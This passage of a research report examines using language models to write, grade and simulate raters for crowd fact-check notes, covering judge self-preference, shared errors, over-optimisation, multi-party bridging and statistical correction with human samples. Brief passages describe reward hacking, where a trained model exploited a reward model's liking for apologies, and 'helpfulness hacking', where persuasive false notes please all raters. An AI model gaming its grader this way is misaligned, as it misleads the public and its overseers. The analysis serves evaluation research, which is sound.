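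The judges also favoured answers from their own developer, ranking its two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other developers did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure mixes a model's preference for its own answer with its preference for its sibling's. The two preferences can be calculated separately if both averages cover the same answers equally. On that assumption, a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other developers did, and its sibling's about 1.2 higher. Using a sibling as the grader would then remove very little of the bias.

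The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so the experiment shows how the models differ from one another but not how far each is from the experts. Self-preference also varies with the model and the task. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% on a different set of questions, with some models underrating their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends measuring the bias against trusted judgments of each answer's quality. For a bridging system, those judgments would be real ratings from people in both camps.

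None of these experiments asked the judges to answer as partisans. If self-preference persists when they do, the bridging algorithm would not remove it. Suppose one model plays every rater and rates notes in its own style 0.10 higher whichever side it is playing. The algorithm subtracts one-sided approval and a rater's leniency toward all notes, but both camps give this bonus and only some notes get it. The algorithm therefore treats the bonus as agreement between the camps and includes it in the note intercept, which gives the model's notes a lead of about 0.10 over equally good notes by people.

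The bonus may also vary between drafts. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges rated predictable text more highly than people did. If so, selection would favour the most predictable draft even when one model wrote every candidate.

### Errors that models share

A grader from another developer should have less reason to favour the writer's style, but it may still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges had to decide whether written answers were correct without seeing the solutions. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form and used those answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

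similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term is necessary because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.81 + 0.01). If two models with the same accuracy match on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The paper's measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

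Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

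Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, even among models with different developers and designs. In data from one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. They used questions with correct answers, so their figures don't apply directly to predicting approval.

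Ansari and colleagues recommend using a panel of graders to protect against self-preference. A mixed panel can dilute each model's bias toward its own style, but it cannot correct a mistake that every model makes. Partly shared errors also limit the benefit. If the errors of eight graders have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their ratings reduces error only as much as averaging 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ratings.

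### Edited headlines and simulated Republicans

*Can AI Debias the News?* comes closest to testing circular grading on partisan texts, because one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, both edited news headlines and simulated their readers. The researchers took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US channel, the ten that conservatives had trusted least in a pretest of 20. In the first experiment, o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder synonyms. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act".

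In the experiment, 176 Republicans read either the original or the edited version of each headline, assigned at random. They rated how biased against conservatives it was, how trustworthy it was, whether it told the whole story, and how open they were to considering its perspective. The researchers then created 176 simulated Republicans by giving o3-mini each participant's age, gender, race, trust in the media, cognitive flexibility, attachment to conservatives and familiarity with each headline's topic. Each simulated Republican rated the same versions as the matching person.

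A second experiment let o3-mini reframe the headlines in a more conservative style. The same headline became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". This time 176 conservatives and 172 liberals took part, and o3-mini simulated the 332 participants with complete data. The table shows how much each kind of edit changed conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

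| Rating | Synonyms, people | Synonyms, o3-mini | Reframing, people | Reframing, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Openness to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The synonyms had no detectable effect on people, but all four simulated effects were statistically significant. In direct comparisons, the simulation overestimated the effects by 0.22 to 0.36 points. An operator who relied on o3-mini would have adopted an edit with no detectable benefit.

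Reframing worked on people, as the simulation predicted, but the simulation overestimated the changes in perceived bias and in whether people thought the headline told the whole story by about two and a half times. Its error on trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance. It also correctly predicted that reframing would work better than synonyms, so it would have been useful for choosing between the two methods, but not for deciding whether either was worth using.

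When 100 other Republicans saw the original and the synonym version side by side, they rated the synonym version slightly less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 on a 100-point scale. People can therefore notice the softer wording when they compare the two versions, but it made no difference when they saw only one. The simulated readers reacted to the softer wording even though they also saw only one version.

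The simulation also mispredicted which readers would respond most. Reframing worked best on human readers who distrusted the media, but in the simulation it worked best on readers who identified strongly with their political side.

Self-preference is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, and every one predicted that the synonyms would work. In the second experiment, GPT-5 overestimated the effect of reframing more than any other model on three of the four ratings. Together, these results look more like a shared error about how readers respond to wording than like self-preference. The study also cites a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which models from several developers generally overstated effects, so a model may exaggerate the effect of an edit it didn't write.

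To separate these explanations, researchers would need edits written by people and by several developers' models, and would need each model to simulate readers of every edit. If the overestimate were largest when the same model wrote the edit and simulated its readers, self-preference would be part of the cause.

Approval can also rise because the content changed. In a separate check, conservatives thought that reframing had altered a factual claim in 38.1% of judgments, compared with 24.0% for synonyms. The results held after the researchers adjusted for how closely people thought the two versions matched in meaning. A grader that predicts only approval would still not penalize a factual change unless it lowered predicted approval.

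### When a higher predicted score means lower approval

The draft with the highest predicted score usually has a lower true score than predicted, but it can still be better than a draft chosen at random. A worse problem is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point beyond which raising the predicted score lowers the true one.

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model writes a good text 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the grader gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it overrates a feature of the bad text. The grader seems sound on ordinary output because it scores good texts above mediocre ones and bad texts are rare.

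The table extends this example to a system that writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score.

| Drafts written | Winner's average predicted score | Winner's average true score | Chance that the bad text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

Having the grader choose among four drafts helps, but when it chooses among 100, it nearly always picks a rare text that it overrates, which is much worse than an unscreened draft. Supernotes also chose from 100 drafts, but people preferred its choices to unscreened drafts, so its rater model evidently had no flaw this severe on the posts in that study.

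Training a model on a predicted score can push its outputs further than selecting among drafts, because training changes the model and can make a rare kind of text common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true score rose with the square root of how far training had moved the model's outputs from their starting point, and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "true" score came from another model that stood in for people. The experiment shows one model's score diverging from another's, and human approval might start to fall at a different point. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same problem appears when a system only selects among drafts.

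An imperfect grader doesn't always cause a decline, since one that scores every text too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). The damage comes from errors that favour particular texts, which the writer can then learn to produce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model in training exploited this so persistently that the training collapsed.

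A grader's ability to rank existing outputs only partly predicts whether this will happen, according to research cited in *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on robot training.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues propose training note writers with such a predicted score as the reward. The score would be the note intercept expected from the predicted ratings of various types of user. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a small group of people who compare pairs of responses, whereas their method would learn from the whole community's ratings. Li and colleagues present it as a research direction and report no experiment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on scientific citations.

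Predicting the ratings separately should make it harder for a writer to earn a high reward by pleasing only one camp. But it doesn't protect against "helpfulness hacking", in which a persuasive but false note pleases both camps. Li and colleagues expect this risk to grow as models improve at research, because a model could assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim.

If people rate a polished false note at 0.45 and a plain accurate one at 0.38, even a perfect predictor of their ratings will score the false note higher. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would only confirm that preference. The operator needs a separate fact check that can block a note no matter how highly people would rate it.

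The bland style Li and colleagues warn about could crowd out more expressive human writing. Rewarding novelty, as they suggest, would keep some variety, but it could also reward unusual notes that nobody finds useful, so the operator has to decide how much approval to give up for novelty.

Li and colleagues also suggest helping raters by having one model attack a note while another defends it. This could expose a misused source that a hurried rater would miss. They acknowledge that such tools could make the same errors as AI writers. If the writer and both debaters share a false belief, neither debater will question it, and the rater may trust the note more after reading an argument that seemed thorough.

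### Systems that predict agreement with their own statements

Two systems outside Community Notes already use predicted agreement to choose among AI-written statements. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, helps a group with differing opinions find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes its procedure as a simulated election.

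Each member first writes an opinion. One language model uses these opinions to write perhaps 32 candidate statements for the group. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on what that member wrote. The system uses these predictions to rank the candidates for each member, then combines the rankings to select statements. Members then rank the selected statements and write critiques, which the system uses to produce revised versions.

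People supply the opinions, and the writing model was trained on statements that participants rated highly. The reward model, which grades the statements, was trained on people's rankings of earlier AI-written statements. This makes the system much less circular than one model grading its own writing.

People also judged the final statements. The evaluation involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because the writing model might have beaten the mediators without them. Participants also never saw most of the candidate statements, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future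 of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences among candidates instead of collecting them directly.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses the objection that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, even if every prediction is right. On this view, participants should be able to trace, contest and change how a statement represents them. The critiques allow some of this, but a model still determines how they are used.

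Generative social choice aims instead to produce a set of statements that together represent a population, so that a minority can have a statement of its own. The language model has to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and write new statements that a given group would like. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proves that if a model did both tasks perfectly, the resulting set would give fair representation to every large enough group with a shared view. With five statements, a group would be large enough if it made up at least a fifth of the population.

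The paper tested how closely a real model approaches that ideal, using a survey of 100 US residents about abortion. Participants explained their views at length, then rated how well each of five example statements captured those views on a seven-point scale, giving about 500 human ratings to compare with the model's predictions. The five statements expressed distinct positions, so they were a fairly easy test for a grader that would later have to choose among many similar statements.

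*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, uses GPT-4o both to write statements and to predict people's preferences. The mathematical guarantee still applies, but only to the preferences that GPT-4o predicts. If GPT-4o overestimates how much a group likes a statement, the set of statements can represent the simulated population fairly but leave some real people without a statement they accept.

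The follow-up describes writing as the harder task and compensates for weak statements by considering many candidates. This helps if the predictions are sound, but more candidates also make it more likely that the grader will overrate one.

### How far human ratings break the loop

One reply to the charge of circularity is that a grader fitted to human ratings adds information from outside the writing model. The Supernotes experiments by De and colleagues support this reply, since people preferred screened drafts to unscreened ones by the same model.

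Human ratings become less useful to the grader as the writing model's output moves away from the texts that people rated. New ratings can update the grader, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on human feedback only slows over-optimisation and helps less each time. Retraining also can't correct the grader's wrongful rejections if people rate only the texts it passed.

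Li and colleagues' main safeguard is that only people rate notes. This breaks the loop at publication, because models' approval alone cannot put a note on the site. Human readers would also have exposed the useless synonyms in the headline experiment. But raters can protect the public only from faults they notice, and a filter may send them the drafts whose faults are hardest to see.

Repeated attempts make an inaccurate draft more likely to pass. A collaborative note can have up to eleven attempts at its automatic checks, counting the retries that De and colleagues describe. If the accuracy check wrongly passes 10% of inaccurate drafts, and the writer produces a new inaccurate draft each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%, assuming the attempts are independent. Raters may still reject that draft, but the retries will have selected one whose errors the accuracy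 check misses.

Human ratings also reveal little about a preference that the writer and the filter share. Among the medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better from the model judges. A filter with the same preference could pass a long note that people would score at 0.41 and block a short one that they would score at 0.45. Raters would then publish the long note, which would count as a success for the filter, and they would never rate the short one.

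Notes written by people are the main safeguard against this, because they reach raters without any model's approval. If raters keep preferring human notes to AI notes on the same posts, the operator can see that the models are missing something. Li and colleagues worry that human contributors may lose interest as AI writers take over more of the work. Raters would then see fewer notes that no model had selected.

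## Divides other than the American left and right

Researchers who prompt language models to answer as partisans mostly use two personas, such as a Democrat and a Republican. But X runs Community Notes worldwide, and in many countries two personas can't cover the main political camps. Several parties may compete for votes, and people may also be divided by region, religion, language or attitude to the state.

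Coalitions also make bridging harder, because it requires identifying who usually disagrees, and that can depend on the subject. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, point out that majorities in that parliament form separately for each policy. Two groups that vote together on farm subsidies may oppose each other on migration.

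Studies of Twitter from before 2025 found different political divides in different countries. *Your most telling friends* (2021) found that the main axis among French members of parliament and their followers ran from left to right, and that a second axis separated supporters of European integration from opponents. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found a left-right divide in eight of the nine countries it covered. The exception was Germany, where the main split was between establishment and populist politics. *Multipolar social systems* (2022) found that the strongest axis in Spain explained only 46% of the variation in opinion around the 2015 election and 57% around the April 2019 election.

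### Three camps, two personas

Suppose a country's raters are 45% left-wing, 45% right-wing and 10% supporters of a regional independence party, who stand midway between the other two on most national questions. Note P corrects a false claim about the budget but adds that the region is a drain on the treasury. Note Q makes the same correction without that remark.

| | Left | Right | Regionalists | Midpoint of left and right | Average of the three camps |
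|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Note Q | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

A panel of left and right personas would choose P because none of them objects to the remark. Counting the regionalists as part of the right would not change the choice. Approval of P on the enlarged right would be 69%, so the midpoint would be about 75%, still above Q's.

Human ratings wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either, because the live algorithm uses a single axis. If that axis runs from left to right, with the regionalists at zero, no note factor can account for their objection. Without the penalties, which the earlier examples also leave out, P's level is its overall approval of 74%. Subtracting the global intercept of 0.30 gives P a score of 0.44, above Q's 0.42. If raters disagree mostly about independence, the axis puts left and right together at one end and the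 regionalists at the other. P's level then drops to 50% and its score to 0.20, so X wouldn't show P.

An operator who simulates all three camps still has to choose how to combine their ratings. Averaging the camps equally gives a camp with a tenth of the raters a third of the influence. Requiring majority approval in every camp gives each one a veto, which might work with three camps but could block almost every political note in a country with ten parties.

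### What the Community Notes axis follows in 13 countries

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026) tests whether the algorithm's axis matches national politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted the core rating model to 133 million ratings from before March 2025, with all countries combined.

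X doesn't link raters to their public accounts, so the researchers looked at the people whose posts received notes. They estimated each person's politics from the members of parliament that person followed, then placed these people on two scales from the Global Party Survey, in which experts assess political parties. One scale runs from left to right, and the other measures hostility to elites and institutions.

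If the algorithm's axis follows a political divide, a post author's position on that divide should predict whether notes on their posts have positive or negative factors. The table shows the AUC for this prediction in seven of the countries. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main national divide is the axis that best explains which members of parliament people follow.

| Country | Main national divide | Left-right | Anti-elite | Both scales |
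|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Across all 13 countries, the main national divide predicted the sign with an average AUC of 0.81, so the algorithm tends to find the split that matters locally. But that split isn't always between left and right. In Argentina, the anti-elite scale predicts the sign far better than the left-right scale, so a pair of left and right personas would represent the wrong disagreement. In Brazil, even the two scales together predict it less well than the main national divide, which suggests that raters there also disagree about something neither scale measures. The four American figures are identical,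 probably because any scale built from two parties' positions puts people in the same order.

Most contributors also rate notes about the United States, which complicates these results. Of those who rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one. Notes on right-leaning authors' posts had negative factors in every country, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this consistency to people who rate notes from several countries. The study therefore shows that one shared axis matches many national divides fairly well, but not that the algorithm would detect a divide that exists in only one country, such as the regional one in the example.

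The test also covers only authors who follow at least three members of parliament and whose posts were still online. Authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a Helpful note, compared with 15.1% of other annotated posts.

### Notes about elections

Even where the algorithm finds the right divide, it rarely publishes notes on the most divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about elections with all notes from the same country, from a month before each election to a week after.

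| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation became Helpful. Prominent political accounts also had low rates. About 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts had a Helpful note, as did fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account.

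Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design, because one camp can keep an accurate note off the site by rejecting it. The gap between election notes and other notes doesn't show how many accurate notes were blocked this way, since election notes may also be weaker or more one-sided.

Better simulation would not close this gap, because a panel that reproduced every camp perfectly would still predict that most election notes fail to be published. Publishing more of them would require a different rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X decides how much polarising content goes unresolved when it sets the publication threshold and the penalties in the rating model.

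### Languages with few raters

A note can also fail because too few raters read its language. When Andreou and Sirivianos refit the rating model, they also compared ten language communities, which they identified from the script or accented letters in each note.

They first calculated the share of each language's notes that X had published. To hold the number of ratings constant, they then sorted the notes into six bands by number of ratings, calculated each language's publication rate within each band, and averaged those rates, weighting each band by its share of all notes worldwide. The table shows six of the ten languages.

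| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, with ratings held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| German | 62,338 | 30 | 12.13% | 13.20% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

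Only Greek and Hindi notes had publication rates below the global rate. With ratings held constant, the Greek rate rises to 11.68%, statistically indistinguishable from the global 10.85%, while the Hindi rate stays lower at 9.29%. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that the Greek shortfall comes from a lack of raters, not from how the algorithm treats Greek notes. They have no explanation for the Hindi shortfall.

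The Greek correction depends on a small number of popular notes. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings did worse than the global average in every band. Those with 100 to 499 ratings did much better, at 30.7% against 17.7% globally, but there were only 254 of them. The adjustment is also imperfect because publication brings in ratings, so a high count is partly a result of being published. X has additional scoring models for particular regions and languages, but none determined the status of any of the 149 published Greek notes.

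Simulated raters look most useful in these languages because they could supply the missing ratings, but the shortage of human ratings also makes the simulation hard to check. If a Korean note has 15 ratings, split evenly among three camps, each camp's approval rate rests on five people. The standard error is then about 22 percentage points, so a tester couldn't tell whether a simulated camp was off by even 20 points on that note. Averaging over many notes would help, but there are only 916 in Korean, and half have 15 ratings or fewer.

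On average, Greek notes lie closer than other notes to the centre of the left-right axis (0.28 against 0.39) and further from the centre of the second axis (0.46 against 0.31), which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. A simulation that works in English could therefore miss much of what Greek raters disagree about if an operator adapted it by using a Greek left-wing persona and a Greek right-wing one.

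Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in languages that lack them and suggest that machine translation could let more people rate each note. They advise against lowering the publication threshold for small languages, where a coordinated group would need the fewest people to take control.

### Simulated respondents outside the United States

Early tests outside the United States used models that are now several generations old. *Vox populi, vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz 2025, first circulated in 2024) compared GPT-3.5's predictions of how German survey respondents voted with the survey itself, both overall and for subgroups. The model leaned towards the Greens and the Left party. It captured the tendencies of typical voters but missed more complex reasons for their choices.

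Münker compared his liberal, moderate and conservative personas with South Koreans as well as Americans. The mean squared error was 0.859 for Koreans and 0.808 for Americans, which means typical errors of about 0.93 and 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The models were only slightly worse on Koreans and not very accurate on either group. The personas used the same one-word labels for both countries, but "conservative" may not mean the same thing in South Korea as in the United States.

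The most successful simulation of a multi-party system concerns politicians. Kreutner and colleagues had models predict 27,770 votes that 710 members of the European Parliament cast on 47 proposals in 2024. Each persona included the member's name, age, country, European group and national party. The prompt also contained the group representatives' speeches about the proposal, in random order and without names. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 because its training data ended before the first vote, so it couldn't have learned the results.

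The largest Llama model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each option by how often it occurs. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666. The model also predicted a group's majority position correctly in 86% of cases. The member's national party was the most informative part of the persona.

The model made most of its errors on far-left and far-right groups, and its predictions were most accurate for centre-left, liberal and green groups. It also predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. In the three-camp example, errors like these could hide the regionalists' objection to Note P. If 60% of simulated regionalists approved of P instead of 20%, its average across the camps would rise from 60% to 73%, and it would beat Q even on a panel that included every camp.

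The model's predictions also depended little on the arguments. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite side, the score of a variant without written reasoning fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. A simulated rater can't help an operator choose between two drafts of a note if its ratings depend little on what the text argues, even though party loyalty may predict votes in a parliament well.

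Ordinary citizens are harder to simulate because they have no public voting record. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used the European Social Survey to build personas for 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones, then took the median correlation across questions.

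| What the Qwen persona included | Median correlation with real national averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same, plus the country's name | 0.52 |
| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 characteristics, including the country | 0.44 |

The whole improvement came from adding the country's name, and further detail about the person did not consistently help. The model's answers apparently reflected a general expectation for each country and barely changed with the individual. Wang also found that averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, ranked countries about as well (0.55) and came much closer to their actual values.

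Bridging depends on differences within a country, so a correlation of 0.52 between countries is of little use for it. Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real individuals never rose above 0.028 in the main tests, whereas a regression on five demographic characteristics reached 0.21. When Wang ran the same personas twice, 95% of the variation within countries was random. Such a model might make left-wing and right-wing Polish personas both sound Polish without reproducing how Poles disagree.

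Two features of the design may have lowered these figures. The personas gave party affiliation only in general terms and didn't name a national party, although the national party was the most helpful detail in the European Parliament study. Most questions also used a numerical scale without labeling its ends. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and ten of those were among the 13 whose scales ran opposite to the wording. On a set of 22 questions, labeling the ends largely fixed the rankings and raised the correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079. This change is easy for any operator to make, but the simulation still performs far worse than the regression.

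### Finding the local camps

An operator who wants simulated raters for another country can look for that country's camps in existing human ratings. The operator fits the rating model to notes from that country or language, then groups raters who judge notes alike. This method needs no party labels and can find divides that nobody thought to ask about. However, it needs at least two factors to represent three equally distant camps, because they can't fit on one line.

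This approach requires many local ratings. Across all languages, the most active 10% of raters give 61.5% of the ratings, so in a small language a few enthusiasts could look like a political camp. Including their ratings of American notes would help to place them, but mainly by their views on American politics.

Camps found this way also have no names, so an operator can't simply describe them in a prompt. The sources their members cite can help identify them. For 109 American news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.74 between an outlet's political slant and the average position of the contributors who cited it. A rater-history model avoids the problem by using positions directly, but the one behind Supernotes was trained on 2.1 million ratings of English notes, and there are fewer than 2,000 notes in Greek.

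The alternative is to build personas from a local survey. The operator picks the questions that divide the country most, measures how common each combination of answers is, and writes personas in those proportions. This requires no ratings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five parties, three regions and two attitudes to the state make 30 types of person, each of which needs several personas. Good surveys are also expensive and infrequent, and the European Social Survey doesn't cover India or South Korea.

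The model may also give the added details the wrong weight. In Wang's study, adding household income and other socioeconomic facts made the national averages less accurate. Suchecki and Florès, whose personas included personal values, found that values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third for real people. Country accounted for a smaller share of the models' answers than of people's. An operator who adds a regional or religious identity to a persona therefore risks making its answers depend too much on that identity.

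A survey may also measure the wrong divide. Results from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that personas built on left-right position and hostility to elites, the obvious choices for a survey in Brazil, would miss part of what separates Brazilian raters.

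## Correcting simulated ratings with a small human sample

An operator with thousands of simulated ratings can correct their average using a few hundred human ratings. The correction works even if the simulation is badly wrong, but it can't fix the score of a single text, and it saves few human ratings unless the simulation is good.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Suppose an operator wants to estimate the average rating that right-leaning raters would give 10,000 AI-written drafts on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated right-leaning rater scores every draft, and the average is 0.60. The operator then picks 100 drafts at random and has a right-leaning person rate each one. The human ratings average 0.48, while the simulated ratings of the same drafts average 0.62. The simulated ratings were 0.14 too high on average, so the operator subtracts 0.14 from 0.60 to get a corrected average of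 0.46.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average simulated rating of all drafts + average of (human − simulated) over the rated drafts

The 100 human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 0.48. The corrected estimate is lower because the simulation scored the sampled drafts slightly higher than the full set (0.62 against 0.60), which suggests that the sample was, by chance, slightly better than the full set. The simulated ratings add precision by correcting for such chance differences.

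*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the method to a classical technique in survey sampling. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes using it with simulated participants in social science, treating human answers as the gold standard. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists expensive human ratings of helpfulness among the method's natural uses.

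### Why the rated drafts must be a random sample

The simulated average over all drafts equals the true human average plus the simulation's average error. If humans rate a random sample of the drafts, the average error on that sample is the same as on all drafts, apart from chance. Subtracting it from the simulated average therefore removes the bias, however large the errors are.

A small human sample may fail to correct simulated ratings when people choose what to rate. Suppose a simulation overrates sarcastic drafts by 0.30 and rates the rest accurately. If a fifth of the drafts are sarcastic, its average rating is 0.06 too high. If volunteers skip the sarcastic drafts, comparing their ratings with the simulated ones reveals no error, and the estimate stays 0.06 too high. Ordinary Community Notes ratings carry this risk because contributors decide which notes to rate.

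Some of the people asked to rate drafts may decline, even when the drafts are chosen at random. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) presents a version of the correction for this problem. The method gives more weight to ratings from underrepresented kinds of rater and text, and it trains a model to predict human ratings, with persona ratings as one input. The estimate is valid if either the weights or the model's predictions are good enough.

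That remedy fails if people decline because of the rating they would have given. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a similar correction on artificial data. The bias stayed below 0.03 when nonresponse depended only on known traits and one of the two models was right. When nonresponse depended on the missing answers themselves, the bias was about 0.23, and 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Their correction also requires a record of everyone invited, including those who never answered.

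The simulation must not have been trained on the human ratings used to correct it. A model that has memorised people's answers appears to make no errors on them, so there is nothing to correct. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 74 people's answers, then tried to correct it with the same answers. The version that wrote out its answers estimated the average accuracy rating of false claims at 1.57 on a four-point scale. The correction raised the estimate only to 1.58, while the true average was 2.04.

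### How many human ratings a simulation is worth

The operator can also give the simulated ratings less than full weight, w:

estimate = human average on rated drafts + w × (simulated average on all drafts − simulated average on rated drafts)

In the first example, a weight of 1 gives 0.46 and a weight of 0 gives the human average, 0.48. The best weight is the covariance between human and simulated ratings divided by the variance of the simulated ones, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. With that weight and unlimited simulated ratings, n human ratings are worth

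n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated ratings. The table shows what 100 human ratings are worth. The last column assumes that simulated ratings vary as much as human ones.

| Correlation | With the best weight | With full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |

A weak simulation only slightly reduces the number of human ratings needed. If simulated and human ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the operator needs 91 human ratings instead of 100 for the same precision. At 0.6, the operator needs 64. Giving a weak simulation full weight is worse than ignoring it, because its variation adds noise to the estimate.

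Simulated answers tend to correlate weakly with individual people's answers. At the correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for survey answers, combining 100 human answers with simulated ones would give the same precision as 107 to 109 human answers alone.

### What the correction has saved in practice

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers to three US survey questions, one about diet and two about opinions. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With the correction and a tuned weight, the averages were off by about 3% to 5%.

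The gains were much smaller. With tuned weights, the simulated ratings increased the value of the 100 human answers by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case. With full weight, they reduced it by about a third or more. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.30 across the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 people.

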